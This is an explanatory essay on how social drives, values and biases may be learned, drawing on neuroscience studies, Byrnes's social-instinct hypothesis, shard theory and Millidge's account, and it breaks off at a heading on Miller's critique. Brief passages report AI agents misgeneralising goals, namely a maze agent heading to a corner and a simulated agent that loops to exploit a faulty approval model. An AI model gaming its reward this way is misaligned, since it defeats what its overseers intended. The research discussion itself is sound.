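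Thirty-six of the 40 participants felt lonelier after the day alone. Their craving for company averaged 66 out of 100, compared with 80 for food after fasting, and varied more from person to person. In a later study, *Homeostatic Regulation of Energetic Arousal During Acute Social Isolation*, isolation raised loneliness by 13 points, while going without food raised hunger by 33. Each kind of deprivation increased only the matching desire, so the participants weren't just in a worse mood.

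The brain results are less clear. Tomova and colleagues focused on two neighbouring midbrain areas rich in dopamine neurons, the substantia nigra and the ventral tegmental area. When they defined this region by its anatomy, it responded more to food pictures after fasting than after isolation, but it didn't respond significantly more to social pictures after isolation than after fasting (P = 0.50). The predicted effect of isolation appeared only when they limited the analysis to the parts of it that had responded most to novelty and expected money in a separate task (P = 0.01).

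They also scanned everyone on an ordinary day. To their surprise, isolation hadn't significantly raised the response to social pictures compared with that day, but it had lowered the response to food pictures. In another test, they trained a program to distinguish pictures of food from pictures of flowers using brain activity from hungry people. When applied to brain activity from isolated people, the program distinguished social pictures from flowers with 54 per cent accuracy, where guessing would give 50, but its accuracy was also 53 per cent on the ordinary day.

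People who reported a stronger craving for company before the scan had stronger midbrain responses to social pictures (r = 0.36). Loneliness is therefore probably linked to this region in some way, but the popular idea that brains crave company exactly as they crave food goes well beyond these data. The scans also can't show that the craving is innate, because the same region responds when addicts crave a drug, and that craving is learned.

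### From parenting to comforting

An animal can sense company through touch, but caring about how a companion feels requires more. The best-understood starting point for such caring is parenting. *Neural circuits for mammalian parental behaviour* describes the medial preoptic area, the part of the hypothalamus that contains the isolation and reunion neurons, as the hub that starts and organises care of the young. Female rats with damage there stop building nests and stop retrieving and grooming their pups, though they have no gross problems with movement or perception. Researchers have found similar effects in mice, marmosets and sheep.

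Fangmiao Sun, Weizhe Hong and colleagues (2026) asked whether the cells involved in caring for pups also make mice comfort distressed adults. According to UCLA Health's *Study in mice reveals the brain circuits behind why we help others*, mice that spent more time caring for pups also spent more time comforting stressed companions, and general sociability didn't explain the link. Silencing the neurons that had been active around pups made the mice comfort adults less. A pathway from the area containing these neurons to the dopamine system controlled both behaviours, and both released dopamine in the nucleus accumbens, part of the striatum. The drive to comfort adults seems to have evolved from the older drive to care for young.

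In *Hypothalamic-amygdala gating of caregiving-like prosocial behavior in mice* (Geng, Wang and colleagues, 2026), mice that met a cagemate in pain became stressed themselves, then groomed it and licked its injury. The researchers traced this response to the hormone vasopressin, which the hypothalamus releases into the amygdala. The amygdala cells that respond to vasopressin project to the ventral tegmental area, where they make the grooming rewarding. A commentary, *A vasopressin gate transforms social distress into caregiving*, adds that the stress hormone corticosterone fell in both animals.

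Researchers dispute whether rodents do any of this for the other animal's sake. Prokofeva, Shibamiya and colleagues (2026) point out in *Neural correlates of adversity-overcoming pup rescue behavior in female mice* that a rodent may find a distressed companion alarming and calm it to stop the alarm. A bigger limitation here is that a mouse in pain probably sounds and smells different from a calm one, and an innate detector could respond to that difference. Such a detector would not explain how Nora can worry about her sister in another city after reading a text message.

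### Detecting what someone else feels

In *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2024), Steven Byrnes set out a hypothesis about how innate circuits could respond in a case like Nora's. A May 2026 preprint presents it as a sketch of how the brain connects learned concepts to innate social reactions.

It begins with a flag, a signal in the hypothalamus or brainstem that means "thinking of another person". Innate detectors for faces, voices, touch and ways of walking turn the flag on. The previous section described a short-term predictor, a circuit that learns to anticipate innate reactions. Here, such a predictor learns which thoughts tend to accompany the flag. After that, Nora can turn the flag on just by thinking about her sister.

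The next step, finding out what the other person feels, relies on concepts that people learn from their own feelings. As a child, Nora forms a concept of pleasure from sensations in her own body, and she notices that pleasure goes with smiling. Another predictor learns that when the pleasure concept is active, her innate pleasure signal usually is too. This predictor learns only while she is paying attention to her own body.

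Now her son smiles at her. The flag comes on and, in Byrnes's account, briefly stops her from attending to her own body. Her concepts of feelings then no longer have to match what she feels, so they come to match the rest of her thought, which is about her son. His smile activates the pleasure concept, which activates the predictor. Her brainstem receives a signal that means "pleasure" while the flag is on, and it can treat this combination as "the other person is pleased". The predictor isn't learning at that moment, so the mismatch with her own state doesn't weaken it.

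All this would take a fraction of a second. Byrnes calls it a *transient empathetic simulation*, but thinks the phrase may be too grand for what could be a simple association between a person and a feeling. The simulated feeling also has to be separate from the feeling the other person causes. For example, a bullying boss makes an employee tense even when the boss is relaxed. Byrnes therefore proposes at least two predictors for the same bodily state, one that learns from what the employee sees and another that learns from bodily feelings.

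If he is right, innate social drives can respond directly only to what other people seem to feel, not to what they see or believe. The brainstem has built-in signals for pain and arousal but none for saxophones, so it can use the information that somebody is in pain but not the information that somebody is looking at a saxophone.

Byrnes doubts that social drives come mainly from innate detectors for smiles and frowns, though that would be a simpler theory, partly because blind people seem to have normal social intuitions. This evidence isn't conclusive, since a voice can also reveal how somebody feels, but detecting faces or voices wouldn't explain Nora's reaction to a text message.

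### Compassion, spite and admiration

Knowing that somebody is pleased doesn't yet make it good or bad news. Byrnes adds a setting that runs from friend to enemy. When it is on the friend side, the other person's pleasure is rewarding and their distress is aversive, which produces compassion. On the enemy side the signs flip, which produces spite. The size of the reaction depends on *arousal*, the jolt of alertness that a person causes, which Byrnes takes as a measure of how much seems to be at stake. He draws this as a circuit diagram, but the core of it amounts to a multiplication:

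reward = f × a × p

Here p is how pleased the other person seems (negative if they are distressed), f is the friend-or-enemy setting from −1 to 1, and a is arousal. If a close friend with f = 0.8 and a = 1 is fairly unhappy, at p = −0.5, the reward is −0.4, so seeing their unhappiness hurts. If the same person were an enemy with f = −0.8, the reward would be +0.4. For an equally unhappy person who is friendly but hardly seems to matter, with f = 0.8 and a = 0.2, it would be only −0.08.

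Byrnes says he is unsure what determines f. Part of the answer may be that people gradually move towards the friend side if they are around when good things happen, even if those things aren't social. Nora would quickly have come to see her grandfather as a friend, because he gave her stew when she was cold and hungry.

Byrnes used to think that the wish to be admired needed its own drive. He now thinks it comes from the same circuit, because the flag turns on most strongly at moments when the other person is nearly always thinking about you, such as when they make eye contact or turn to say hello. If they seem pleased at those moments, they are probably pleased with you. After thousands of such moments, a person learns to want "my friend is happy with me" more than "my friend is happy".

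Byrnes's *Social drives 1* (2025) divides the circuit's output into four kinds of reward:

| | The other person is thinking about something else | The other person is thinking about me |
|---|---|---|
| Friend | Sympathy Reward | Approval Reward |
| Enemy | Schadenfreude Reward | Provocation Reward |

Some people care a great deal about being admired but little about others' welfare. Byrnes argues that one circuit could still produce both drives, because their balance depends on what triggers it. Someone who barely reacts to a stranger across the room but reacts strongly to eye contact would mostly learn to want approval. He suggests that many autistic people find eye contact overwhelming and avoid it, so they learn less desire to be admired but as much compassion as anyone.

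Arousal also affects whose approval matters. Byrnes's nine-year-old son works hard to make his parents laugh, but was unmoved by a four-year-old who idolised him.

### Effects of sympathy and approval

Sympathy Reward makes people want to relieve a friend's suffering, but they can satisfy the drive just as well by no longer noticing the suffering. According to *Social drives 1*, they can look away, decide that the sufferer is really fine, or come to see the sufferer as unimportant, as an enemy or as not quite a person. On this view, the same drive that makes people kind also gives them a motive to dehumanise others. Byrnes finds it more puzzling that anyone keeps looking at a suffering friend. He thinks they do so partly because anxiety holds their attention, and partly because they like to think of themselves as people whom others would admire for their compassion.

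Sympathy can also lead people to override what others want. On its own, it would favour slipping an antidepressant into an unhappy friend's drink. Byrnes thinks the wish for the friend's approval usually prevents this.

Byrnes's *Social drives 2* (2025) attributes much more to Approval Reward, including the wish to help, the habit of claiming credit and dodging blame, the pursuit of status, and conformity to norms. The paper uses this reward to explain why conformity is selective. For example, thirteen-year-olds copy seventeen-year-olds, who impress them, but ignore the norms of forty-year-olds. Because thoughts alone can trigger the circuit, people can reward themselves by imagining how they look to others, which Byrnes thinks most people do all day.

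One reader objected that a wish for approval can sustain norm enforcement but can't start it, because punishing a liar wins approval only if people already see punishment as a sign that someone values honesty. Byrnes replied with a two-stage explanation. People first get angry at each other over ordinary conflicts, such as whether the family will have pizza or sushi. Everyone then learns that anger at an action shows that a person thinks it is bad, so showing anger becomes a way to impress those who agree. This is plausible, but Byrnes came up with it only after hearing the objection, and it relies on people coming to see a family member as an enemy over a choice of dinner, without specifying how that happens.

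Other objections concern mixed feelings, such as admiring a rival or feeling sorry for a wounded enemy soldier. Byrnes thinks the friend-or-enemy setting can flip within a second or two as attention moves from one aspect of a person to another. This answers these objections but makes the hypothesis harder to test, since almost any reaction would fit some combination of attention and setting.

Byrnes is as confident about the flag for thinking of another person as he is about the innate detectors and the predictors. He feels "pretty good" about the brief reading of feelings, although the idea was largely new when he published it. He describes the specific drives (compassion, spite, and the desires to be admired and feared) as "much more new and speculative" and at best oversimplified.

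### Empathy as a by-product

Empathy may not need a special circuit. Beren Millidge, an AI researcher, argues in *Empathy as a natural consequence of learnt reward models* that it arises by default from how mammalian brains work, although evolution could then build on it. Brains have to generalise from past rewards to new situations. "He has hurt his hand" resembles "I have hurt my hand", so some of the bad feeling carries over. Ilya Sutskever has similarly suggested that people model others with the circuits they use for themselves because this is efficient, and that empathy is the result.

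*Why Does Empathy Have an Off-Switch?* reverses this account, proposing that our ancestors first evolved circuits for modelling other apes and then used them to model themselves. As a result, a model of someone else's emotion overwrites the signal that people read as their own. On this account, empathy is on by default for anyone who seems similar enough, and it has lasted partly because it was useful.

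In *Against empathy-by-default*, Byrnes replies that the two situations aren't very similar, and that brains easily learn to feel differently about situations that share some features. The learning rule from the previous section shows how this can happen. Suppose a child has learned that eating stew is worth 1, and her brain represents a meal with two features, "eating" with weight 1 and "someone else" with weight 0. When she first watches her brother eat, her brain predicts a reward of 1. None arrives, so with a learning rate of 0.25 the weights fall to 0.75 and −0.25, and the next time she watches him the prediction is only 0.5. Her own meals keep pushing the weight for "eating" back up. In the long run the weights approach 1 and −1, so the predicted reward for watching her brother eat approaches 0.

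A by-product of generalisation should therefore fade with experience unless something protects it. In Byrnes's account, the brain protects it by switching off learning while the flag is on. A defender of the by-product view could instead argue that the brain can't learn to separate its own pain from other people's completely, because it uses the same cells for both. But people evidently can separate them to some extent, since a dentist doesn't flinch at every patient.

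The two sides partly agree, because Byrnes's account of how people read others' feelings also depends on overlap between concepts of one's own feelings and other people's. They disagree about whether this overlap is enough by itself to make people care. Spite suggests that it isn't, because an enemy's pain can be pleasant, whereas merely switching off a shared circuit would produce indifference. But people may learn some of this pleasure, since they often gain when a rival loses. Geng and colleagues' results in mice fit a mixture of the two views, because the observers first came to share their cagemate's stress, and a specific innate pathway then made helping rewarding.

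### Approval as a learned reward

The wish for approval could also be learned. A smiling parent is more likely to feed, hold and play with a child than an angry one. Signs of approval would therefore gain value through ordinary temporal difference learning, as predictors of food and comfort, just as the smell of onions did for Nora. Adults can want to be admired without thinking of food, just as Nora came to the kitchen without thinking of nutrients.

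*The Role of Social Reinforcement in Norm Transmission and Cultural Evolution* argues that approval and disapproval have worked as reward and punishment since early in human history, and that this is partly why norms spread. The argument would hold whether approval is a primary or a learned reward.

Byrnes has two main arguments against the view that these drives are learned. First, a learned want disappears when no reward follows it, unless people consciously pursue it as a means to something else. But friends, jobs and partners all depend on approval, so a learned want for approval would rarely go unrewarded long enough to disappear. Second, people within one culture differ in how much they care about status, and he thinks nearly everyone would learn to care about it if doing so were just a good strategy. This isn't strong evidence either, because people in the same culture have different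 parents and different successes, and may learn different things from them.

The research on mice rules out an extreme version of the learned account, in which company matters only because it comes with food. A cloth tunnel with no food in it partly satisfied the mice. The research leaves open a milder version, in which touch is innately rewarding and approval gets its value from touch. Children's growing concern with their parents' approval, which the next section discusses, could begin this way.

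### Telling the accounts apart

In many everyday situations the accounts predict the same behaviour. Byrnes acknowledges this about one rival, the theory that people want to please others only to gain prestige. A better test would be to look for the circuit. He suggests starting with an innate detector, such as the one for faces, tracing where its signals go, and studying each of those places to find the flag.

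If researchers found the flag and silenced it, then on Byrnes's account an animal would still recognise that a companion was in pain, but it would care much less, and any spite towards its enemies would also weaken. On the by-product view there is no flag to find, and care should persist as long as the circuits for the animal's own pain are intact. The closest experiment to this test is by Sun and colleagues, who showed that mice use particular hypothalamic neurons when they comfort others. That counts against a pure by-product account in mice, but the researchers chose those neurons for their role in parenting and didn't study spite, approval or absent companions. Researchers also can't yet silence the neurons for the friend-or-enemy setting, because those neurons are, as far as Byrnes knows, "not yet known to science".

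Researchers could test the learned account of approval with a different experiment, in which people repeatedly receive praise from a source that clearly can't do anything for them. If people value approval only because it predicts other benefits, the praise should lose its appeal. Byrnes's circuit would keep rewarding the praise as long as the source still seemed important, but a source that can't affect anyone's life may soon seem unimportant. Researchers would therefore have to measure arousal throughout and compare people for whom it stayed high.

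Byrnes expects little from psychological tests like those one reader proposed. One would record the cheek and brow muscles of people thinking alternately about a rival's good and bad qualities, to see whether admiration and condemnation ever occur together. Byrnes answered that he could easily explain either result, because nobody would know what the participants were really thinking about or how their faces reflected the underlying signals. He does make at least one falsifiable prediction, that people with low arousal, such as thrill-seekers, will tend to want status more than they feel compassion, but he hadn't checked it and doesn't consider it a strong one. He has more hope for a complete wiring diagram of a mouse brain, which he expects within years and which would show what the hundreds of small cell groups in the hypothalamus connect to.

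## How values and biases are learned

As a child, Nora found a bowl of stew rewarding for a few minutes. The man who made it has since died, but she still keeps the anniversary. An account of learned values has to explain how brief rewards can create values and why those values persist after the rewards stop.

### A baby and a juice pouch

Quintin Pope and Alex Turner proposed *shard theory* in 2022 as an answer. They assume that the cortex starts with mostly random connections, that it learns by predicting its own inputs, and that reward trains the brain's decisions. Their main example is a baby who comes to value juice.

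At first the baby only flails. Her hand happens to close on a juice pouch, some juice reaches her mouth, and an innate circuit detects the sugar and produces a reward. *Credit assignment*, the process that identifies which earlier brain activity led to a reward, then strengthens that activity, including the impulse to grab when a pouch is in front of her.

After enough repetitions, seeing a pouch makes her reach for it. Pope and Turner call a learned influence like this a *shard*. It affects her decisions only in situations like the ones in which she learned it, so it has no effect while she is in the bath.

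Meanwhile her cortex is learning what juice is, where it comes from, and that a pouch still exists when it is behind her. Rewards now strengthen behaviour that uses this knowledge, such as turning round for a pouch she can't see and, later, crawling to the kitchen for one. Her juice-seeking comes to depend more on her concept of juice than on any particular sight.

An older child can also imagine what will happen if she does one thing or another, and her shards affect which plan she chooses. A simple way to write this is

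score(plan) = a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + …

where *a* is how active a shard is in the present situation and *b* is how strongly it favours the plan. Suppose a pouch is in view and an aunt is in the room. The juice shard is active at 0.9 and a shard for company at 0.5, and each gives a score of 1 to its own plan and 0 to the other. The child goes for the juice, by 0.9 to 0.5. If someone covers the pouch and the juice shard drops to 0.2, she goes to her aunt. Her behaviour looks inconsistent, though nothing about her has changed except what she can see.

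*The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary from CHAI, the Berkeley research centre where Turner then worked, applies the same steps to friendship. A friend's smile produces a reward, which strengthens the thoughts that led to it, such as deciding to meet the friend or tell a joke.

Planning can also protect a shard. Someone who wants to be healthy may walk home by a route that avoids the sweet shop, so her liking for sweets never becomes active and no further rewards strengthen it. Similarly, a man who loves his dog can foresee that a certain choice would turn him into someone who neglects it. His present love for the dog gives him a reason to avoid that choice, so he doesn't need a separate desire to keep his values stable.

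An artificial learner that Pope described on the podcast AXRP (2023) gives the theory some support. Researchers had trained a program to reach a piece of cheese in a maze, always placing the cheese near the upper right corner. When they moved the cheese, the program still headed for the corner. Turner's group examined the program more closely and found that it went to the cheese if it was nearby and to the upper right otherwise. A single reward had produced two goals that depended on the situation. This shows that shard-like influences can form, but a maze program is far simpler than a baby.

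### Reward and what the learner wants

In *Reward is not the optimization target*, Turner argues that reward shapes a learner without becoming what the learner wants. For example, someone goes out for pizza with friends, and the first bite produces a reward. Credit assignment strengthens the thoughts that led to the bite. Those thoughts were about the friends, the nearby pizza shop and the slice on the plate, rather than reward, so she becomes keener on pizza and friends. If she had been thinking "this pizza is going to be so rewarding", credit assignment would have strengthened that thought too. Turner accepts that people can come to care about reward this way, but expects it to be a weaker motive than the others.

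An addictive drug that somebody has never tried is the best example of a large reward that people may not learn to pursue. Some reinforcement learning algorithms are proven to find the most rewarding behaviour. One of them, value iteration, keeps a table of all situations and passes the value of each reward back, step by step, to the situations that lead to it. With a discount factor of 0.9, a reward of 1,000 that is ten steps away is worth 1,000 × 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 349 now, which is more than a reward of 10 within reach. A person who learned this way would go to great lengths to get cocaine, even without having tried it. But the proof holds only if the learner knows the reward for every option or keeps trying them all, and people do neither.

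Suppose a friend offers Nora cocaine, which she has never had. Her estimate of its value comes from what she associates with it, say −3 for wasting money and −10 for letting her son down. The total is −13, so she says no. Suppose the drug would actually produce a reward of 20. That can't influence her choice, because her estimate changes only when she receives the reward. If somebody slipped her a dose, the prediction error would be 20 − (−13) = 33, and with a learning rate of 0.5 her estimate would rise to 3.5, making the drug mildly attractive after a single dose. Addiction is more complicated than this, but the example shows how a reward learner can avoid a large reward. Steven Byrnes makes the same point when he says that nobody gets hooked on a drug just by understanding how it works.

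In 2023 Turner added a note that limits the argument to algorithms that adjust behaviour directly, without using a model to predict outcomes. People do use such a model, at least for important decisions, so they can learn that certain things feel good and then plan to get the feeling. Turner also concedes that most people, unless they were very hungry, would rather have the pleasure of pizza without the pizza than the pizza without the pleasure. This is a large concession, because Turner defines a reward optimiser as an agent that reliably makes that kind of choice, although pleasure may not be the same as the brain's reward signal. But many who would give up the pizza would presumably refuse a pill that made them feel loved by friends they didn't have. So the claim that reward never becomes the goal is too strong for people, but the weaker claim that they also come to want many other things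 looks right.

### What shard theory leaves out

Nobody has said exactly what a shard is. The theory has no procedure for finding one in a brain or deciding where one ends and the next begins, so the baby's interest in juice could be one shard or a dozen.

Shard theory is hard to test because a shard can form around almost anything that came before a reward, so nearly any adult value fits the theory once we know about it. Pope told AXRP that the theory can't predict much about which values will develop, because some humans are evil and a theory that ruled this out would be wrong about humans. When a reader asked for falsifiable predictions, Turner suggested testing the theory's assumptions. It would fail if the brain didn't use reinforcement learning, or if evolution had built most of human motivation as specialised modules. But Byrnes's account also relies on reinforcement learning, so confirming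 that assumption wouldn't favour shard theory over his. The next section covers a separate challenge, the evidence that many values are partly heritable.

Parts of shard theory are also older than its name. In *The Hungry Brain* (2017), the neuroscientist Stephan Guyenet describes how regions of a lamprey's brain compete to control its muscles. Each region sends the striatum a signal for one action, such as fleeing or feeding, and the striatum lets the strongest one through. This similarity to shard theory makes the idea of competing influences more believable, but evidence for such competition doesn't support anything new in the theory.

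Shard theory has a more serious gap concerning reflection. *Shard theory: is it true for humans?*, a 2024 review by Rishika Bose, finds that the theory resembles conditioning, in which animals learn to associate situations with outcomes, but leaves out how higher-level thought influences learning. A contributor to the online discussion *What should we think about shard theory* thinks the theory describes animals better than adult humans, and expects its assumptions to fail as a learner becomes more intelligent and reflective.

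For example, if Nora gave up lamb as soon as she read about slaughterhouses, no history of rewards for eating lentils would explain her decision. Pope and Turner could reply that she already cared about suffering and had just learned a new fact, which is probably true in many cases. But people sometimes start with sympathy for particular people and animals and end with a general principle that they apply to insects, strangers and people not yet born. The AI researcher Richard Ngo calls this *value systematisation* and thinks shard theory neglects it. Turner agreed that there was a substantial gap between describing shards and explaining how they combine into a reflective person.

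### Values as cultural concepts

In *Computational anatomy of human values* (2023), Beren Millidge gives language and culture a much larger role. Millidge thinks human values are mainly concepts that the cortex learns from other people and are only loosely tied to innate drives.

On this account, a child hears adults talk about honesty long before she cares about it. Her cortex learns the concept by predicting what people say and do, much as a language model learns from text. She can then tell which actions people will call honest, but the concept doesn't motivate her. It starts to motivate her when adults praise her for telling the truth, and when they repeatedly use "honest" alongside words she already likes, such as "good".

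How much such concepts affect behaviour depends on how well a person's basic needs are met. Food, water and shelter produce strong rewards when a person lacks them. Someone who is warm and well fed gets few such rewards, so she has a lot of freedom about what to do. Millidge thinks people in this position ask themselves what they should do, and answer from what they have learned about how someone like them behaves. The cortex also sends signals to the brain areas that produce dopamine, so a learned concept can generate something like a reward of its own. Cultural roles should therefore strongly influence people who are comfortable, and lose influence when following them threatens survival.

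Millidge also explains how values can spread between ideas that have no logical connection. Suppose the brain represents each concept as a list of numbers and estimates the concept's value from them. In a simple example, each list has two numbers and the value is the first. Cycling is (1, 0), so its value is 1, and vegetarianism is (0.2, 1), so its value is 0.2. If Nora's friends constantly talk about the two together, her cortex will represent them as more alike. Vegetarianism might move to (0.8, 0.6), which raises its value to 0.8 even though she has had no new reward and heard no argument. Millidge thinks this is how propaganda works and why people's opinions on unrelated political questions tend to go together.

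This account explains conversion and persuasion better than shard theory does, but Millidge calls it speculative and "almost certainly incorrect in many aspects". It has obvious difficulty explaining hunger strikers, who hold to a cultural value while starving. Learning concepts and valuing them may also be less separate than Millidge suggests. *Value signals guide abstraction during learning*, a brain-imaging study, found that areas involved in valuation help build abstract representations by influencing the visual cortex. What a person cares about may therefore affect which concepts she forms.

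Byrnes thinks innate rewards are less sparse than Millidge does. A person who isn't cold or hungry still wants to impress her friends, and Byrnes thinks impressing them is as much a primary reward as eating. If so, comfortable people aren't short of rewards, and hunger strikers may be getting a strong one from their comrades' admiration. Millidge accepts that status is rewarding but doubts that it explains most of what people do, because they pursue status through more complicated ideas about how to live.

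Byrnes also sees nothing special about words. People can value one meaning of a word and not another, some find it hard to say what they value, and some have little inner speech. Millidge replied that by "linguistic" he meant abstract concepts in general, which removes most of this disagreement. The dispute about rewards matters more for recovering values. If Byrnes is right, a few social drives might explain much of adult life, whereas if Millidge is right, one would mostly need to study the culture.

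The philosopher Peter Carruthers takes a position between these two in *A Domain-General Adaptation for Tribal Value-Acquisition*. He asks why beliefs about what is good affect people's feelings so strongly. For example, Plassmann and colleagues (2008) found that people enjoyed the same wine more when they thought it cost $90 than when they thought it cost $10. Carruthers suggests that our hunter-gatherer ancestors needed to acquire their group's tastes, fears and norms quickly, and that evolution gave them a general ability to do so. The genome would then specify a way of absorbing values without specifying the values. Millidge's account also predicts that beliefs affect feelings, but without a special adaptation, because the cortex influences the areas that produce rewards. The wine experiment therefore can't be used to decide between the two accounts.

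### When the caregiver leaves

Rong and Kleiman-Weiner (2024), in *Value Internalization*, suggest that children learn to predict their caregivers' approval and then use the prediction as a reward. This would explain how good behaviour trained by approval could continue when nobody is there to approve. They tested the idea in a simulation.

A program moves around a five-by-five grid with three obstacles and a green square. Each step forward subtracts 0.045 from its total reward. A simulated caregiver gives a reward of 0.4 whenever the program reaches the green square, and the grid has no other rewards. With the caregiver present, a four-step trip to the square yields 0.4 − 4 × 0.045 = 0.22. Without the caregiver, it yields −0.18, so the program does better by staying still. An ordinary reinforcement learner learned the task over 6,000 rounds, then stopped reaching the square soon after the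 caregiver left.

The researchers then added a second network, which learned to predict the caregiver's reward for each action in each situation. The total reward became

U = Rₑ + P·Rₛ + (1 − P)·Rᵢ

where Rₑ is the reward from the environment, Rₛ is the caregiver's reward and Rᵢ is the predicted one. P is 1 when the caregiver is present and 0 otherwise. With this addition, the program carried on as well after the caregiver left as it would have done with the caregiver there.

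The agent could also learn new things without its caregiver. Rong and Kleiman-Weiner trained it in grids with one obstacle, then removed the caregiver and let it practise in grids with five. It did significantly better than a copy that had stopped learning, and about as well as one that still had the caregiver. Predicting whether someone would approve of an action is easier than working out a whole route, so the prediction can remain accurate in places where the agent's old habits fail.

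In another version, the caregiver rewarded the program only when a different character reached its goal, which required the program to move a boulder out of the way. The program kept helping after the caregiver left.

When the researchers gave the second network only a twelfth of the usual training data, the program's internal reward kept rising, but the program reached the green square less and less often. It had found loops that its faulty model of the caregiver scored highly. A child with too little guidance might similarly satisfy her own conscience while doing things her parents never wanted.

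The prediction lasts because the second network learns only while the caregiver is present. If it also learned while the caregiver was absent, it would soon predict no reward, and the behaviour would disappear. Byrnes's predictors solve a similar problem by switching off their learning at certain moments. The simulation assumes that the learner finds approval rewarding, so it can't show whether that drive is innate. It shows only that this kind of internalisation would work, because the researchers didn't compare the program with children.

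Rong and Kleiman-Weiner also note that a caregiver would more naturally praise the program for moving the boulder, but the program would then learn that moving boulders is the goal. Children usually understand that an adult is praising them for helping. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy study the same confusion in AI systems in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*. The rewards people specify often mix what they want for its own sake with what they think will lead to it, and even a slight mixture can produce badly wrong behaviour. But human values may often start out as means to something else. Nora's useless step in the stew recipe perhaps once served a purpose, and she now keeps it for its own sake.

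### Where biases could come from

A cognitive bias is a systematic departure from some standard of good reasoning, such as consistency. Pope and Turner suspect that many biases, like values, are by-products of learning. If different situations activate different shards, a person's choices won't always be consistent, even if no gene specifies the inconsistency.

Turner's inaccessibility argument gives some support to the idea that biases are learned, since no innate circuit could recognise thoughts about a pension. But a bias may not depend on recognising anything. For example, if the brain registered every loss more strongly than an equal gain, people would be biased about pensions without an innate circuit that recognises thoughts about them. The argument is therefore weaker for biases than for values.

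Biases can also result from limited time and computing power. *Anchoring* is the tendency for estimates to stay too close to a number that a person has just considered. In *The anchoring bias reflects rational use of cognitive resources*, Lieder, Griffiths and colleagues (2018) explain it as a sensible compromise between accuracy and effort. Suppose a first guess is wrong by 40, each round of thought halves the error, and a round is worth the effort only if it removes more than 4. The error falls to 20, then 10, then 5. A fourth round would remove only 2.5, so it is best to stop there, which leaves the estimate off by 5 in the direction of the first guess. Any learner that had to limit its thinking would do something similar, whether it evolved to stop at that point or learned to from experience.

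### Losses, gains and capuchins

*Loss aversion* means that losing something matters more to people than gaining the same thing. If losses count about twice as much as gains, a person will refuse an even chance of winning £150 or losing £100, because the £100 loss counts as much as a £200 gain. *Framing* is a related effect in which people's choices depend on how the same outcomes are described. Tversky and Kahneman (1981) asked people about a disease that would kill 600 people. When the options were described as lives saved, 72 per cent chose saving 200 for certain over a one-in-three chance of saving everyone. When the same options were described as deaths, 78 per cent preferred the gamble.

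Human culture can't be the only source of these biases if other primates have them too. Chen, Lakshminarayanan and Santos (2006) taught capuchin monkeys to exchange tokens for pieces of apple. One experimenter showed a monkey one piece and handed it over. The other showed two pieces but always took one away before handing over the rest. The monkeys received one piece either way, but they strongly preferred the first experimenter. In another test, both experimenters gave one or two pieces with equal probability, and the monkeys chose the one who sometimes added a piece more often than the one who sometimes removed a piece.

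Silberberg and colleagues (2008) offered a simpler explanation. Taking a piece away takes time, so the monkeys had to wait longer for food from the experimenter who removed one. The group's experiments with monkeys and humans suggested that this delay could account for the preference. Delay doesn't explain as easily why capuchins' preference reversed in a later study by Chen's group. The monkeys took more risks when the options looked like losses than when they looked like gains, as people do in the disease problem.

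Krupenye, Rosati and Hare (2015) found a similar effect in 40 chimpanzees and bonobos. The apes chose an option more often when it began as one piece of fruit and sometimes became two than when it began as two pieces and sometimes became one. These results make it likely that some sensitivity to gains and losses is older than humans, but they don't show that it is hardwired. Every ape has often seen food and then received it, so an ape that sees two pieces may expect two and be disappointed to receive one.

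Experience seems to affect people's biases. Apicella and colleagues (2014) studied the Hadza, who live by hunting and gathering in Tanzania. They gave each person one of two similar items and offered to swap it for the other. With no bias, about half should swap. About half of the Hadza in remote camps did, but those with more contact with markets and tourists tended to keep what they had, as people in rich countries do. Economists usually attribute this tendency to loss aversion. If they are right, any innate loss aversion either doesn't extend to possessions or is weak enough for experience to cancel it.

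Walasek and Stewart (2015) reported that they could remove or reverse loss aversion by changing the range of wins and losses that people saw in the experiment. André and de Langhe (2021) disputed this, arguing that the comparison was misleading because the groups had faced different gambles.

Language is another source of framing effects in people, though not in monkeys. Mandel (2014) found that many people take "200 people will be saved" to mean at least 200, which makes it a better outcome than "400 people will die". The effect disappeared when he wrote "exactly 200". Chick, Reyna and Corbin (2016) still found a framing effect after removing the ambiguity, so language probably isn't the whole explanation. The most plausible account combines language with an innate tendency and experience. Primates seem to share a tendency to judge outcomes against an expectation, which is an efficient use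 of a limited brain, and experience affects what people expect and how much a loss bothers them.

### The Müller-Lyer illusion

In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two lines have the same length, but the one with arrowheads pointing outwards looks shorter than the one with tails that spread away from its ends. Segall, Campbell and Herskovits (1966) tested the illusion in more than a dozen societies, most of them in Africa, and reported large differences. American students judged the lines equal only when the one with arrowheads was about a fifth longer, while San foragers from the Kalahari were hardly fooled. Segall and colleagues suggested that people who grow up among rectangular buildings learn to interpret such angles as the corners of rooms and walls, which makes the line with spreading tails seem further away and therefore longer. The study became a standard example of how culture can shape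 even basic perception.

Amir and Firestone (2025) argue in *Is Visual Perception WEIRD?* that this explanation is wrong. Fish and birds also see the illusion. It works with curves and dots in place of straight lines, and people experience it by touch, even if they were blind from birth. The old cross-cultural data are inconsistent and don't reliably track how many right angles people grew up with.

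Some of the best evidence comes from children in India who were born with dense cataracts. Gandhi and colleagues (2015) tested nine of them, aged 8 to 16, just after surgery had given them useful sight. The children saw the illusion immediately, even though they had had almost no time to learn about the corners of rooms by looking at them.

This makes it very unlikely that the illusion depends on growing up around carpentry. But the illusion may be a side effect of an innate shortcut rather than a specific evolved bias about arrows. To save effort, the visual system may locate the end of a line by averaging over a small area, which would pull the apparent end towards the fins.

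Amir and Firestone's argument covers only one illusion, and culture may still affect other kinds of perception. When Kroupin and colleagues (2025) showed people a pattern containing both rectangles and circles, participants in Britain and the United States mostly noticed the rectangles first, while Himba villagers in Namibia mostly noticed the circles first. But this difference may reflect what people have learned to look for, which is a much smaller effect than seeing the length of a line differently.

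## What the heritability of values shows

Studies of twins and adopted children suggest that shared genes do a good deal to make adults alike, and that a shared home adds little. If childhood rewards build adult values, we might expect sisters who grew up together to want much the same things. Nora's younger sister ate the same stews and heard the same stories about their grandfather, but she would happily miss the anniversary dinner to go travelling.

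In October 2022 the evolutionary psychologist Geoffrey Miller used such studies to criticise shard theory, which holds that past rewards build a person's values. He thought the theory came too close to treating the newborn mind as a blank slate.

### Miller's case

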